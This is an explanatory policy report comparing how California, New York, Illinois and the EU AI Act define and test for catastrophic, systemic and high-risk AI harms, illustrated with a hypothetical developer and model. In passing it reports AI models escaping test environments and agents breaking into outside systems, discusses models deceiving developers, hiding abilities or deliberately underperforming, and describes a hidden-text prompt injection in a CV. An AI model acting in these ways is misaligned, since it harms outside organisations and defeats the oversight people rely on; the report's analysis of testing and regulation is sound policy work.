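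| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously hurt | "mass casualties" | more than 100 | more than 50 |
| Financial damage | at least $500 million | more than $1 billion | more than $1 billion |
| Number of incidents | for cyberattacks, one or several related ones | one incident, scheme or course of conduct | one incident |
| Cyberattacks covered | those on critical infrastructure | those the model conducts or assists | those without meaningful human supervision |
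| Harms not on the list | grave harms of comparable severity | not covered | not covered |
| Outside audits | from 2028 | from 2030, by committee amendment | none |

The July 2025 draft would probably have covered the five attacks at $250 million each, as a single scheme or course of conduct. It would probably also have covered Wren's attack on the power grid, which a gang supervised, because assisting a cyberattack was then enough. The draft also covered conduct with "limited human intervention", a looser test than the final one, and any serious or violent felony rather than the four crimes now listed.

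SB 1047's clause on comparable harms would have been useful against dangers that nobody had foreseen in 2024. But developers cannot design a test for an unnamed harm, and they could not have known in advance whether the attorney general would consider a harm comparable. SB 53's list of harms is more predictable, but it excludes any new kind of catastrophe until the legislature amends it.

One change widened the definition by lowering its threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50. Most of the other changes narrowed or weakened the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments "to address opposition concerns" removed the audits, added the exclusions for public information, equity and federal activity, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also ended public disclosure of assessments of internal use. The amended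 text was dated 5 September, six days before the committee's hearing, and staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

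The greater loss for testing was that SB 53 left out the duties SB 1047 had attached to its definition. SB 1047 would have required a developer to identify, before training began, specific tests sufficient to give reasonable assurance that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would then have had to assess the finished model, and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer would also have needed the ability to shut the model down completely, which critics called technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

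Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections also apply to SB 53, which he signed a year later. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and does not take into account the setting in which people use a model. It differs mainly in requiring much less of the companies it covers, so a poorly defined scope places less of a burden on them.

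New York went through a similar process more quickly. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, also used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion, and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's text, and the amended act has no release ban. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also largely mirrors California's law, apart from its audits. The four cases above should therefore have much the same result in all three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists a Michigan bill among those that take this approach.

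### What developers have to write

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover the risks of using the developer's models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

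The framework also determines much of what appears in the transparency report for each new model, so if it commits the developer to little testing, the report will be thin. The developer must publish a new report when it substantially modifies a model, and its framework must explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial. If Larkfield retrains Wren to be much better at chemistry, Larkfield's own rule determines, at first, whether the public gets a new account of the weapons tests.

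Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The July 2025 draft would have required companies to publish these assessments. The summaries are now confidential, so outsiders may learn nothing about a model that a company uses internally for months and never releases. Committee staff considered the period of internal use particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release.

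None of the ten subjects comes with a required test or passing score. AEI considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. If a statute had prescribed a particular set of biology questions in 2025, every leading model might be able to answer them by now. But the flexibility also lets two companies describe the same danger at very different levels of severity and still comply.

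### Three companies' frameworks

In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework written specifically for SB 53. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. These categories closely follow the statute's, except that the framework does not limit cyberattacks to those a model carries out without supervision.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was in force when SB 53 took effect, matches California's list less closely. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It places nuclear and radiological weapons, which California lists, in a secondary group of research subjects, and California's definition does not include self-improvement. OpenAI also sets a far higher threshold for harm. Its framework addresses "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths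 or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

The gap may matter less for biology than the figures suggest, because OpenAI's "High" level depends on how much a model helps novices create known threats, and the test for that would look similar whether an attack might kill 60 people or 6,000. The gap could be wider for cyberattacks, where a company looking for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage might give less attention to a model that can cause $2 billion.

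Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Manipulation is not on California's list, but it is one of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, wants Google DeepMind to make its thresholds measurable and to say which internal body could stop a release over executives' objections. It also accuses the company of backsliding on its commitments to pause.

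SB 53 permits that kind of backsliding. A developer can weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can penalise a company for breaking its current promises, but can do much less if the company replaces them with easier ones. Publication at least lets critics compare the two versions.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

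In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the release had broken SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against the model's own behavior, such as deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

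OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI acknowledged that its framework was worded ambiguously, but told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. The Midas Project also doubted the finding on autonomy, pointing out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in independent measurements of how long a task an AI can complete alone.

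The two sides disagreed about when a safeguard in OpenAI's own document applied, not about how well the model could hack or what any phrase in the statute meant. SB 53 contains no rule about long-range autonomy, so if OpenAI had never promised these safeguards, its critics would have had nothing to complain about. This gives a company a reason to write vaguely, because it can be caught breaking any precise promise it makes.

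Ambiguity may be a weaker defence than it appears. SB 53 makes an exception for false statements about compliance that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation, and the statute has no such exception for it. A court could accept that OpenAI sincerely believed its reading and still find that it had not followed the framework. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is under 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as a large frontier developer.

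The complaint came from outsiders who compared two public documents, and the law relies heavily on such people. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is more favourable, describing an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to check their claims.

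The statute's text is closer to the critics' description. California's emergency office receives summaries and incident reports, but SB 53 does not let it inspect a model, repeat a test or demand the unredacted framework. The attorney general might obtain such evidence in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue. *Trust but Verify* itself concludes that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

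### Audits in Illinois and verification in California

Illinois has gone further than the other two states by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the auditors must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. They can see all the materials they reasonably need. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency have access to the full report, and the developer publishes a high-level summary.

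An auditor would have had access to the autonomy tests and to the staff who interpreted the framework, and so would have been well placed to examine the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the audit checks compliance with the framework, so it cannot make up for a weak one. If Larkfield promised an uplift study with 20 science graduates, the auditor would check that the study took place and Larkfield acted on the result as promised. If Larkfield promised only to "consider biological risks", the auditor might find full compliance without learning anything about what Wren can do.

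It is also somewhat unclear who will do this work. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices. But in a letter opposing a California bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said there were few standards for the audits or the auditors' conduct. These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but their complaint is plausible because the profession is so new. Committee staff saw it as one reason California had repeatedly considered AI audit requirements but enacted none.

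California responded by regulating AI auditors first. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits after that. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. These organisations can assess AI systems and models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

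According to the committee's analysis of the June draft of SB 813, an ordinary auditor would check whether a system met the legal minimum, while a verification organisation would judge whether it substantially exceeded that minimum and was safe in operation. The second task would bring an outsider much closer to testing the model. However, the draft's safety standards were voluntary, and the two laws do not oblige frontier developers to hire anyone. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing and California's might conflict with them.

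Some companies now accept more than the states require. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties of models above a computation threshold, with power to block or reverse a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The definition of catastrophic risk does not include automated research because such research makes other dangers grow faster but does no direct harm.

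On 18 November 2026 California's government proposed a similar change of direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the governor's office, recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified ways to shut down their models. The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors and, in an emergency, order a shutdown. The release cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

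These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor and the legislature will decide what to do with them. If they adopted the whole list, California would require the shutdown capability and outside checks that SB 1047 contained, and developers would have to meet a safety standard written by the state for the first time.

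## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union (EU) already requires developers to test their most capable models for "systemic risk". California's government recommended a testing requirement, among other changes, in November 2026. The EU's legal definition of systemic risk covers far more kinds of harm than the American state laws do, but the voluntary Code of Practice concentrates the testing on four of them.

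### The definition part by part

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, limits systemic risk to one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. Suppose Larkfield's model Wren is one of the few that can coach a novice through growing a pathogen. If most models can do this three years later, Wren will be no less dangerous, but Larkfield could argue that the definition no longer covers it. The European Commission accepts that the set of covered models may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts to more capable AI. Such a change is reasonable if defences against pathogens have improved in the meantime, but much less so otherwise.

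The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' "reach", such as a very large number of users, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society in general.

Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on a model. If 400 hospitals use software built on Wren, a flaw in Wren could reach all of them, whereas a mistake in one hospital's own settings would affect only that hospital.

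This wording sets no minimum number of deaths or minimum cost, and it does not require the harm to come from a single incident. The Act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so Larkfield could not easily dismiss a very deadly attack just because it is unlikely, which California's definition may allow.

The EU's law could therefore cover two cases that California's doesn't. Sixty deaths over two years linked to one chatbot would be an effect on public health, however many incidents they came from. A market crash caused by lawful AI trading could be an effect on society as a whole, and the Act has no exclusion for share prices. It is harder to establish whether either risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. If a much weaker chatbot could have encouraged the same users to harm themselves, Larkfield could argue that the risk isn't specific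 to those capabilities.

The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, suggest that legislators had a wide range of harms in mind. *Recital 110*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, effects on democratic processes, and the spread of false or discriminatory content.

### Which models count and what their providers owe

Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold after an alert from a scientific panel. A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name, can contest the presumption. According to the Commission, if it rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

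The article also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In the European Commission's text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25, far below what the leading models used. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest it, or explore measures other than computation.

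Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The duty to assess and mitigate risks covers a model's development as well as its sale and use, a point that became important in the autumn of 2026.

None of the four duties specifies a particular danger to test for. Under the Act, providers may rely on an approved code of practice until European standards are ready, and those that do not must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

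### The four mandatory risks

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more destructive
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
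- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

The first three resemble the items on California's list but are broader. They include accidents with weapons materials as well as attacks, and they set no minimum level of harm. Unlike California's definition, the Code also covers cyberattacks that people supervise, such as the criminal gang's attack on a power grid.

A signatory has to test for any other danger to health, rights or society only if its own analysis finds that the danger is systemic.

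### How a provider looks for other risks

Suppose Larkfield has signed the Code. It first lists the risks Wren could pose that might be systemic. The list must draw on the five types of harm in the Act, and the Code gives examples of each, including public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, the environment and concentration of power. Larkfield must consider outside research, what it knows about Wren and similar models, past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

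Larkfield then analyses each risk on the list. Under the Act's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Other characteristics strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, such as materialising faster than anyone can respond, setting off other risks, being hard to reverse, or letting a few people do disproportionate harm. Larkfield must also consider the source of the risk, which could be Wren's capabilities, its tendencies, or its tools and users.

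On this basis Larkfield decides which risks are systemic. If Wren gives lower scores to job applicants with foreign names, the effect could spread through thousands of employers. But much weaker models can show the same bias, so Larkfield might conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and never test Wren on a single job application. (A hiring tool built on Wren would still face the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems.)

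Emotional dependence would be harder to leave out. If users become attached to Wren because it remembers years of conversation and reads their moods better than older models could, its advanced capabilities are a large part of the problem. In either case, Larkfield would have to explain to the AI Office how it identified systemic risks, so officials could challenge a weak argument for excluding one.

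For each remaining risk, Larkfield writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers evidence, runs evaluations, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Larkfield then compares the results with risk tiers it has defined itself, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or someone defeats the safeguards.

If the risk is unacceptable, Larkfield may not continue developing, selling or using Wren until it has dealt with the problem and repeated the assessment. By contrast, California's SB 53 requires a developer to hold back a dangerous model only if the developer's own safety framework commits it to do so.

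### Evaluations and outside evaluators

Under the Code, providers can choose their evaluation methods, such as question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies, but must meet standards for how well they use them. Evaluations must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, using methods as good as those of the people who might misuse it, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, they should have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

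Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the provider searches early and finds nobody qualified. The provider must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To use the second exception, Larkfield would have to show that Wren scored no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences. It would also have to show that Wren created no materially different way for harm to occur and that nothing else about it materially increased the risk.

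The second exception saves providers from repeating expensive tests for every small update. But the earlier model can be one that was on the market before the Code was published, even if it was never assessed under the Code. The provider only has to know that model well and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A danger that testers missed in 2024 could therefore go unexamined in a later model with similar scores.

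After release, the provider must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

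### The model report

The provider must send the AI Office a model report by the time a model goes on the market. The report must include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the systemic risks, an explanation of how the testers obtained each result, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For example, an official could read five of Wren's attempts to plan a cyberattack and judge whether Larkfield had scored them too generously.

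The provider must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what could make that judgment wrong. Larkfield should say so if its argument depends on Wren being unable to work alone for more than a day, and should update the report if a new tool lets Wren work alone for a week. Providers must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public may see much less, because providers have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information. The EU's regulator can therefore get much better evidence than California's emergency office, but outsiders may be no better able to tell when a provider has broken a promise.

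### How the list changed between drafts

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed six types of risk, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*. By the third draft, in March 2025, only four were mandatory.

| Risk | First draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control | listed | mandatory | mandatory |
| Manipulation | listed | mandatory | mandatory |
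| Automated AI research | listed | not a separate mandatory risk | included under loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | listed | optional | provider must consider it |
| Privacy | not listed separately | optional | provider must consider it |

The first draft of the Code of Practice treated automated AI research as a danger because it could make models develop quickly and unpredictably, according to Mondaq's *European AI Office publishes first draft general-purpose AI code of practice*. The final Code mentions models "autonomously creating or improving" other models as a possible cause of loss of control, so signatories still have a reason to test for that ability.

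Discrimination caused a bigger argument. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional*, the drafters apparently reasoned that risks to human rights are not among the main risks arising from the high-impact capabilities of powerful models. This reasoning closely follows the words "specific to" in Article 3(65) and fits the chairs' view that the rules should apply to a few frontier companies. If biased job screening made a model systemically risky, it would be hard to explain why the law exempted hundreds of smaller models with the same fault.

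The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, thought this reading was too narrow. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the drafters required a causal link between high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, and pointed out that Recital 110 mentions bias, discrimination and privacy. The Act's reference to "reach" partly supports CDT, because a biased model that screens applicants for half of Europe's employers does far more damage than an equally biased one with ten customers, even if neither model is especially capable.

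A joint letter from CDT and other civil-society groups, published by CDT (2025), also warned that outside assessors would look only at the risks a provider had selected, and that providers could refuse to give companies using their models information about the other risks. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, objected in *EU AI Act* (2025) to two of the categories that the draft kept, calling them among the most problematic, and to weaker transparency requirements that would hurt smaller organisations.

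The final Code partly accommodated the civil-society groups. Signatories must now draw on discrimination and privacy as examples when they compile their list of risks, so a provider cannot ignore them. But it can still decide that neither is systemic and avoid testing for them, which was CDT's main concern.

### Testing for harmful manipulation

Swinging an election with false, personalised messages would not in itself kill anyone or damage property, so this kind of harmful manipulation falls outside the definitions in California, New York and Illinois.

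The Code defines the risk as enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. The definition would clearly cover a foreign government using Wren to talk to two million voters while posing as their neighbours. It would also cover an attempt to deceive a single central-bank governor, because a governor is a high-stakes decision-maker.

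A political party that asks Wren to write one truthful leaflet is probably not distorting anyone's beliefs. A companion app that talks one lonely user out of cancelling a subscription is distorting that user's behaviour, but on too small a scale to count as a systemic risk. It might count if the app used the same tactic on ten million subscribers.

To test the election scenario, Larkfield could ask several thousand volunteers for their views on a policy, then randomly assign each to talk to Wren, talk to a skilled human campaigner, or read an article on an unrelated subject. It would ask for their views again right afterwards and a month later. To imitate a determined attacker, the testers would give Wren personal details about the volunteers and turn off its usual refusals. They would also need to test Wren's tendencies, not just its abilities, by checking whether it used deceptive tactics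 without being asked.

The results would be harder to interpret than those of many cyber tests, where a model either breaks into the network or doesn't. Volunteers know they are in a study and may pay more attention than voters scrolling on a phone, and nobody can ethically manipulate a real election to measure the difference. The Code also doesn't specify how large a change in opinion is dangerous, so Larkfield might set its highest tier at twice the effect of the human campaigner while a competitor might choose five times.

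Developers had begun testing for persuasion before the Code existed. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o compared the model's political articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The model was not more persuasive overall, though it did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated its persuasion risk as borderline "medium". In April 2025, three months before the final Code, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse.

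Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that November found that the model had not reached the company's critical level for harmful manipulation.

The two companies' public frameworks diverged even though both had signed the Code, which obliges them to assess manipulation for the AI Office. A signatory can put its results in the confidential model report and leave them out of its system card, so a system card with no manipulation section is weak evidence that the signatory skipped the tests.

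### Who has signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta had refused to sign in July. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Article 55 still requires Meta to evaluate any model with systemic risk that it offers in Europe and to mitigate the risks, but Meta has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. It might in principle test for different dangers, although it would need a good explanation for leaving out any of the Code's four.

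### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

For the Code's first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Larkfield's $2 billion revenue, that would be about $60 million, sixty times California's maximum per violation.

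The AI Office has few people to check the evidence it can demand. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the office's AI safety unit.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

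Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that officials had asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The office separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. None of the reported questions concerned manipulation or discrimination. Companies that ignore a request can receive a second one, and can be fined if they still do not answer.

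The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets the Code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It includes a checklist for assigning four jobs: overseeing the company's risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate.

In October, news organisations reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office had found the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models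 that escape from a test environment.

A company could argue that Article 55 does not apply to an unreleased model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If Wren broke into a hospital's computer systems during a test two months before its release, Larkfield could claim that Article 55 did not yet apply to Wren.

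The Commission could reply that Article 55 mentions risks from development. The Commission's guidelines also treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when a company relies on the model for a process essential to a service it sells. Signatories of the Code have also agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

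## High-risk and high-impact uses

Rules on catastrophic and systemic risk are based on what the most capable models can do, so they may never apply to a hiring tool that can't design a toxin or break into a network, even if it wrongly rejects thousands of people. Other rules depend on what an AI system is used for, however small its model. The EU AI Act calls the uses it regulates most strictly, short of a ban, "high-risk". The US federal government has a similar category, "high-impact AI", for its own agencies, and Colorado regulates "consequential decisions".

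### Two routes to "high-risk" in the EU

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, a copy of the amended text, gives two routes into the category. One runs through product-safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and those laws require a third-party assessment of the product. Lifts and many medical devices are examples.

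The EU narrowed this route in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component counts if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count. In a lift, a system that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would count, but one that shortens waiting times by predicting where the next call will come from probably would not. The amendments also moved machinery, such as industrial robots, out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate EU law on machinery by August 2028.

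The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Only the listed uses count, so most AI in these areas is not high-risk. In employment, the listed uses include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Annex III sets no minimum level of harm, so a tool that a bakery uses to choose among ten applicants qualifies as readily as one that a multinational uses.

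Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve each result. In California, by contrast, human supervision can take a cyberattack outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The draft guidelines also treat several AI systems as one if their joint output influences a decision, so a company can't avoid the category by splitting a program that ranks CVs into four parts that each look harmless, or into agents that pass work to one another.

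### The exemptions

A system on the Annex III list is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does only one of these things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
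- prepares material for an assessment

The exemption never applies to profiling, which means automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's performance at work. Most tools that score job applicants therefore don't qualify for it.

The European Commission illustrates the boundary with software that writes job descriptions. The software is exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications and it only turns them into prose. It becomes high-risk if it decides which qualifications the job needs, because that choice affects who gets hired. Converting CVs into one file format is preparatory work, but scoring them goes beyond preparation.

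A tool that condenses each CV into a paragraph is harder to classify. It gives no score, but a summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification could keep that person from getting an interview.

The provider first judges whether its own product is exempt. If it claims an exemption, it must document its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to national authorities on request. It doesn't have to run the tests that the Act requires of high-risk systems, so a mistaken claim could leave a harmful tool untested until somebody complains. The Commission's guidance was meant to reduce such mistakes, but the drafts appeared on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

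### What Articles 9, 10 and 15 require

Suppose a small software company, Marlow, builds a hiring tool called Shortlist on Larkfield's frontier model, Wren. Shortlist reads CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows recruiters the top twenty. The tool is clearly high-risk, and Marlow is its provider.

Article 9 requires Marlow to manage risks for as long as Shortlist is in use. It has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. Before sale, it must also test Shortlist against measures and thresholds it has fixed in advance. The Act does not set the thresholds. Marlow might decide, for example, that changing only the name on a CV may move the score by more than two points in at most 1% of cases.

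Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. It also requires Marlow to examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. If 80% of its test CVs come from men under 40, a good average result is weak evidence of how Shortlist treats older women.

Checking for ethnic bias may require data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally protects. The EU's amendments let providers of high-risk systems use such data only where synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendments extend this permission to providers of other systems and models, and to the companies that use them, but expressly do not require them to look for bias.

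Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For Shortlist, accuracy is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody knows for certain which applicants deserved a high score. If Marlow compares the scores with recruiters' past choices, Shortlist may appear accurate because it reproduces their prejudices. If Marlow uses later job performance, it has no results for applicants whom employers rejected. Marlow must still choose a measure and declare the result in its instructions.

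Robustness is easier to test. Marlow could submit the same CV in two layouts, with a few spelling mistakes, or in Polish and in German, and compare the scores. To test cybersecurity, it could hide a line of white text in a CV telling the model to award 100 points. CAISI used the same kind of attack when it tested DeepSeek's models.

Marlow will generally check its own compliance. Under Annex III, only biometric systems currently fall within the scheme for outside assessors.

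None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

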